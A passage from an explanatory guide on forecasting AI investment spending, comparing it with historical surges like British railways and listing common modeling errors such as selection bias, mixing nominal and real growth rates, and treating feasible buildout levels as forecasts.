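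Railroads had more protection against a fall in spending. Their spending fell 89% in the three years after 1893, but Wachter and Wachter note that the American network still grew from 164,000 miles in 1890 to 254,000 in 1916. Better chips would give AI some protection too.

The modeler should model the bust as a separate path with its own probability. Averaging it with a path of continued growth produces a gentle plateau, which may be less likely than either path.

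### Common errors

Choosing only famous surges makes spending look more explosive than it usually is. Railways and telecoms are on every list because investors put so much money into them, while technologies that looked equally promising but attracted little money are missing. Even the atomic bomb is weaker evidence of explosive spending when a forecaster includes the four major powers that recognized its potential but didn't spend heavily on it during the war. A forecaster who can't state a rule for what got onto the list may be making this mistake. A better list might include every American industry, famous or not, whose investment doubled as a share of GDP within five years. Because the AI surge has already begun, the bias now affects estimates of its ceiling and duration more than predictions of whether spending will take off.

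The mistake of projecting growth from the single best year is easier to catch. British railway spending rose 162% in 1845. Four years at that rate would have multiplied it 47-fold, but it actually rose ninefold. The same test works on AI spending, which would reach $6.4 trillion, or about 17% of US GDP, if it doubled every year from 2026 to 2029.

Comparing spending in current dollars with headline GDP growth mixes nominal and real rates, because headlines usually give growth after inflation. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) release *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) puts third-quarter growth at an annual rate of 4.3% after inflation and 6.2% in current dollars. The gap was much wider in the second quarter, when BEA's earlier estimate put the two rates at 1.5% and 8.0%. Subtracting real GDP growth of 2.5%, instead of nominal growth, from nominal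 spending growth of 22% would cut the estimated time to reach a 6% ceiling from 5.4 years to 4.7.

Using a single price index to convert spending to real terms would misstate the growth of both computer investment and data center construction. Epoch AI points out that investment in computers has grown faster in real terms than in dollars, because chips and servers keep improving, while data center construction has grown more slowly in real terms, because building costs have risen.

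Another mistake is to enter an annual growth rate in a formula that needs an instantaneous one. Wachter and Wachter describe the five companies as increasing their spending by roughly 50% a year from 2022 to 2026, which is equivalent to an instantaneous rate of 40%. With 50% in the formula, spending reaches a 6% ceiling in 2.0 years instead of 2.6. Projecting one year ahead reveals the mistake, because an instantaneous rate of 50% raises spending by 65% in the first year.

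Another error is to count growth that has already happened. By Axios' figures, the four largest companies' spending rose from $31 billion to $359 billion in about a decade, an instantaneous rate of roughly 24% a year. That rate averages years of ordinary cloud growth with a much faster surge at the end, and neither period measures how fast chip production can expand, so it doesn't confirm Davidson's 22%. The error is worse if the modeler starts from spending in 2026 and adds a full surge of the historical size. AI spending has already grown fivefold since 2023, so another ninefold increase, like that of the British railways, would make the total 48-fold, more than even American munitions achieved.

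The last error is to treat a feasible level as a forecast. In the September version of the same study, Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that an AI data center campus costs about $41 billion per gigawatt. Building 183 gigawatts in the United States by 2032, along with work on projects that finish later, would take an average of 3.6% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032. The March version's figure was 2.8%. Both figures are what the buildout would cost if companies carried it out, and companies often don't carry out such plans. About a third of the capital that Parliament had authorized for British railways by 1850 was still unpaid. If the same share of the American data center pipeline were never built, the average would be 2.4% of GDP, which AI spending has already reached.
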